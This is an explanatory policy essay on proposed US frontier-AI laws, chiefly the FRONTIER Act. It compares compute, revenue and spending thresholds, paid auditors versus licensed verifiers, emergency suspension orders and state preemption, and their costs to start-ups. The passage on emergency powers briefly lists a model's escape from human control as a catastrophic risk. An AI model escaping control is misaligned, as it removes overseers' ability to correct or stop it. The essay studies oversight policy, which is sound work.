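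The bill's effect on a start-up would depend on how much compute the start-up needed. One with a $20 million computing budget would exceed the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it spent $2 million a month on staff and idle chips during a year-long pause, it would use up $24 million before it could begin training. A start-up that needed less than 10^25 FLOP might do much better. Algorithms would keep improving while the leaders were paused, so it could catch up with them without crossing the threshold.

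An open-weight group could also keep working below the threshold, but the definition of superintelligence is a particular problem for it because it can't control what users do to its model. It would struggle to show that nobody could "easily" modify the model into something forbidden. After the pause, users might restore a dangerous capability that the agency had removed from an open-weight model.

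### Audits without prior permission

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two had published in June.

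The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers into tiers. It counts revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of the developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
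| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A developer in the lowest tier has to publish a report on its model's intended uses, restrictions and any risk assessments, but it can do so on the day of release and doesn't have to wait for an official to read it. A small company could probably write the report for far less than the $20 million in the earlier licence example, especially if it already tests its models.

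The bill would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration. This resembles licensing, except that the bill gives officials no stated power to refuse a registration. A developer would file its name, offices, main owners and contacts, pay a fee, and renew every year. Failing to do so would bring a fine of $10,000 a day, and other breaches of the transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

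A maximum fine of $1 million a day would be trivial for a large developer but could put a small one out of business. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $55 million a day, so the fine would be less than 2% of its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $100 million a year, the fine would be almost four times its daily revenue. Judges could set a lower fine, but a small developer might not want to risk the company on getting one.

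### Size, spending or compute

The threshold determines which newcomers avoid the cost. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Great American AI Act draft uses the same figure, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act replaced this test with its combination of revenue and spending.

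The next table applies both tests to five imaginary companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The money figures again cover three years.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Over $500 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $30 million | $400 million | Lowest | No |
| Laboratory that sells nothing | None | $5 billion | Lowest | No |
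| Growing developer | $300 million | $2 billion | Large | No |
| Software company with one frontier model | $6 billion | $400 million | Lowest | Yes |
| Market leader | $60 billion | $80 billion | Very large | Yes |

Both tests exempt the start-up, but they also exempt a laboratory that has spent $5 billion and has no revenue. This is a serious gap, because such a laboratory could easily afford an auditor and might be building something very dangerous without any customers to notice. A revenue test is a sensible measure of what a company can pay out of its sales, but investors pay for much of frontier AI, so a test of spending alone would be better here.

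A compute threshold would cover both the laboratory and the start-up. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require official testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would run the programme and every developer above a set amount of compute would have to take part.

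Exempting small developers can be sensible even though they sometimes have accidents. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year and halves the risk of a serious accident. At a large developer that would otherwise have two accidents a century, the audit prevents one a century. At a small developer with one-fortieth of that risk, it prevents one accident every 4,000 years. Auditing 95 such firms would cost $475 million a year and prevent about one accident every 42 years. That money could almost certainly do more good elsewhere.

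But this assumes that a small company has a less dangerous model. If one of the 95 had trained a model as capable as the leader's, auditing that company would be just as valuable as auditing the leader, and a size exemption would miss it. Small companies with such capable models will probably become more common as algorithms improve and developers learn to copy the abilities of larger models. The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier is a reasonable compromise, because officials at least learn that such a developer exists and what it has found.

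Distillation could still keep a developer below 10^26 operations, and so outside even this tier. Officials couldn't respond by lowering the threshold, because the bill only lets them raise the compute, revenue and spending figures. A dangerous model below the thresholds would stay outside the rules until Congress acted. This protects small developers from the gradually falling thresholds that Anderljung and colleagues' approach might produce, but the rules would cover a shrinking share of dangerous models if algorithms improved quickly.

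The bill closes one loophole by counting the compute used to train the original model together with that used for any later training. Like S. 5616, it could therefore cover small companies that adapt a large open-weight model, though it would impose lighter duties.

### Regulating the company

The higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act regulate the developer rather than each model. One safety framework has to cover all of the developer's frontier models, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They thought rules tied to a single model's training compute would quickly become outdated, and suggested using a company's spending on AI research as the trigger instead.

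Large developers would have to report to the government on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This approach suits the accidents of 2026. Most of them happened during tests rather than after a release, so a licence that applied only to releases would not have covered them.

It is also easier on newcomers than licensing each model. A company below the tier boundary doesn't have to pay for an audit, and one just above it has 90 days to hire an auditor and publish its framework. Costs still jump at the boundary. Suppose the audit and the rest of the large developer's duties cost $5 million a year. A company that had just passed $50 million of revenue over three years would be earning about $17 million a year, so compliance would take 30% of it. The burden is lighter than that suggests, because under the spending test the company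 would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over those three years. The $5 million would add only 1.5% to its average yearly spending.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, but the developer pays its auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to lower their standards as they compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards, but it does not explicitly empower the state to write more detailed rules. Apart from the developer's wish to do the right thing, the main check on a careless auditor would be the chance of a lawsuit after something went wrong.

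Such a market could also favour large developers because auditors could come to depend on their fees. An auditor that earned half its income from OpenAI would be reluctant to upset it, but would lose little income by being strict with a start-up that paid for one small audit. A bad report on the start-up might even help the auditor look independent.

The Great American AI Act draft would address this by licensing the auditors, called independent verification organisations. They would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would issue the licences and could revoke them if an organisation lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 budget, and let it charge fees to verifiers and large developers.

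Under the draft, every developer with revenue above $500 million would need a licensed verifier. The FRONTIER Act requires one only for very large developers, while those in the middle tier can choose an unlicensed auditor. It forbids both groups from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a different auditor the following year.

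The verifier has more to lose than an ordinary auditor. If it approves a developer whose safeguards then prove inadequate, the government must revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that would have worked. But it can be sued only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Congress would be relying on officials to punish a careless verifier, so the scheme's quality depends heavily on their willingness to do so. Bullock notes that the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

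The immunity covers the verifier but not the developer, which affects competition. By contrast, an early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers certified by private bodies some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Suppose certification costs $5 million and halves a developer's expected legal bills. A leading developer that expects to pay $200 million would save $100 million, while a start-up that expects to pay $4 million would save only $2 million, less than the certificate costs. Such certification is legally voluntary, but customers may soon start asking why the start-up doesn't have it.

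Another California proposal, AB 1405, would in its 2025 form have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain AI audits. A register like this places little burden on developers and helps them find an auditor, though enrolment alone doesn't show that the auditor is any good.

A shortage of verifiers could recreate the delays of licensing. If the government licensed only three and all were busy with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a company that had just become very large would have 90 days to hire a verifier, but none would be available. The FRONTIER Act has two measures that address this risk, though neither guarantees that such a company could find a verifier. The requirement would start only a year after the first verifier with spare capacity got its licence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

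Charging developers by revenue and letting the regulator assign auditors would address the cost to small developers and the independence of auditors. If a $100 million testing programme divided its costs equally among ten developers, each would pay $10 million. If it charged in proportion to revenue, a leader with 60% of the industry's revenue would pay $60 million and a start-up with 0.1% would pay $100,000. If the regulator assigned auditors, developers could not shop around for a lenient one, but they also could not replace a slow or incompetent one, so they would need a way to complain. Neither federal proposal goes this far.

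### What an auditor's bad report leads to

Bullock's main complaint about enforcement in the Great American AI Act draft is that a developer could hire a verifier, open its records, receive a terrible report and then do very little about it. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. A very large developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The government would receive both. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. But the bill has no general penalty for failing to carry out the recommendations.

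A model passes these assessments if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could favour the company with the most customers. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each with expected catastrophe costs of $200 million a year. If one model's customers gain $2 billion a year from it and the other's gain $100 million, only the first model passes. Start-ups would avoid this problem because only very large developers face the assessment. The verifier could also avoid much of it by comparing a model's extra benefit with its extra risk, rather than simply counting its customers.

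### When officials are slow or mistaken

A deadline protects a newcomer only if the newcomer benefits when officials miss it. Under licensing, the developer usually has to wait until officials act, whereas under an emergency-order system it can continue unless they act.

| Rule | If officials make no decision |
|---|---|
| A3356, first licence application | The developer keeps waiting |
| A3356, change to a licensed system | The change is approved |
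| China's register | The developer keeps waiting |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The pause continues |
| FRONTIER Act, before an emergency order | The developer carries on |
| FRONTIER Act, after a provisional order | The order ends within 45 days |

Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, so a licensing authority can't simply copy A3356's rule for updates. The law could instead require the authority to explain a missed deadline, refund the fee or let a court set a new date. These measures would cost the public little and give officials a reason to look at small applicants' files.

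The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also come from certain causes, such as help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from human control.

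The process has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for this, the secretary has to explain why in writing.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, must share the information behind the order, and has to justify it.
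3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. Before then, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew a final order only with new findings based on the current facts. A federal court in Washington can review it.

A mistaken order could still do great damage. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The 45-day provisional suspension would take up 92% of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays on top, and a final order could extend the suspension to 135 days before new findings were required. A start-up with a single product might close before a court reviewed the order.

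Even so, the FRONTIER Act's process would be a clear improvement on what happened to Anthropic in June. The company received no written details of the government's concern about Fable 5, and Bullock criticises the lack of due process. Under the bill, the order would have had to describe the danger in reasonable detail, set out any restrictions, and state the conditions for lifting the order. The secretary would have had to send a copy to Congress within three days. But Anthropic got its model back after 19 days, so the bill's court review would have come too late to help it.

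The bill also tries to stop officials from using other laws to avoid these safeguards. Its emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an order that bypassed this process. This would probably have ruled out another export-control letter on those grounds, but officials could give a different reason, such as a smaller security risk. It is unclear whether an informal request like the one to OpenAI would count as a restriction if the company agreed to it.

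A developer that is catching up could also face an order under the bill for matching an ability that its larger competitors already sell. The bill's definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The exclusion would not have covered help from those models, though Anthropic could still have claimed that such help was "publicly available", a phrase elsewhere in the definition.

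Published rules would help newcomers. The FRONTIER Act gives a new official, the under secretary for AI security, 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, through the usual process of public comment on a draft. A company with no White House contacts could read these requirements, unlike the unpublished framework of August 2026. Final emergency orders would also be public, with redactions, but provisional orders would not have to be, even though they could determine which customers keep access to a model during its most valuable weeks.

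### Federal rules and state rules

One federal rule can be cheaper to follow than several state ones, particularly for a company without a legal department. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The bill also appears to bar states from requiring outside certification or approval of frontier models on these grounds, so it would probably rule out a state licence for them.

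The June draft went further and would have suspended for three years all state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), this could displace the three state laws on frontier developers, while Bullock expected courts to apply the suspension more widely. He considered the draft the best federal plan so far but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall.

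State laws have given developers some room to do the minimum. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a very general account of its safety work. A federal regulator with power to set minimum standards could demand more, which would reduce the advantage careless developers have over careful ones. That advantage also distorts competition, though critics of licensing mention it less often.

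In November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that were less strict, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. States could then add to the federal requirements. If they regulated only large developers, as California and New York have, the additions would barely affect start-ups. If a state revived a broad licence like A3356, a start-up might have to meet its requirements or stay out of that state, while larger competitors could spread the cost over customers in all 50 states. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

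### What the new Congress could pass

Both bills will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the old one passes them in its last weeks, which looks unlikely. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, though Crowell & Moring reports that it had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

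Voters gave the new Democratic majorities some reason to act. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

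With these numbers, something like the FRONTIER Act has a better chance than a general pause. The Act has Republican supporters, leaves most developers free to release models, and limits how officials can use their powers. A restriction on emergency orders might also appeal to members of both parties who disliked how the administration treated Anthropic. The redraft puts some of this support at risk, because Republicans such as Obernolte wanted to override state laws in return for accepting federal rules.

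Several Democrats want to go further. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. This could leave the leading developers with the strongest models anyone may legally sell. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process for testing and verifying models, led by the government's standards institute. Its effect on newcomers would depend mainly on who pays for the tests and how long they take. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to shut down their systems, which an open-weight developer can do only for the copies it runs itself.

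Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Developers may therefore face new state requirements in 2027 before they know whether a federal law will replace them. A company that has to prepare for both will need more lawyers than one that can wait to find out.
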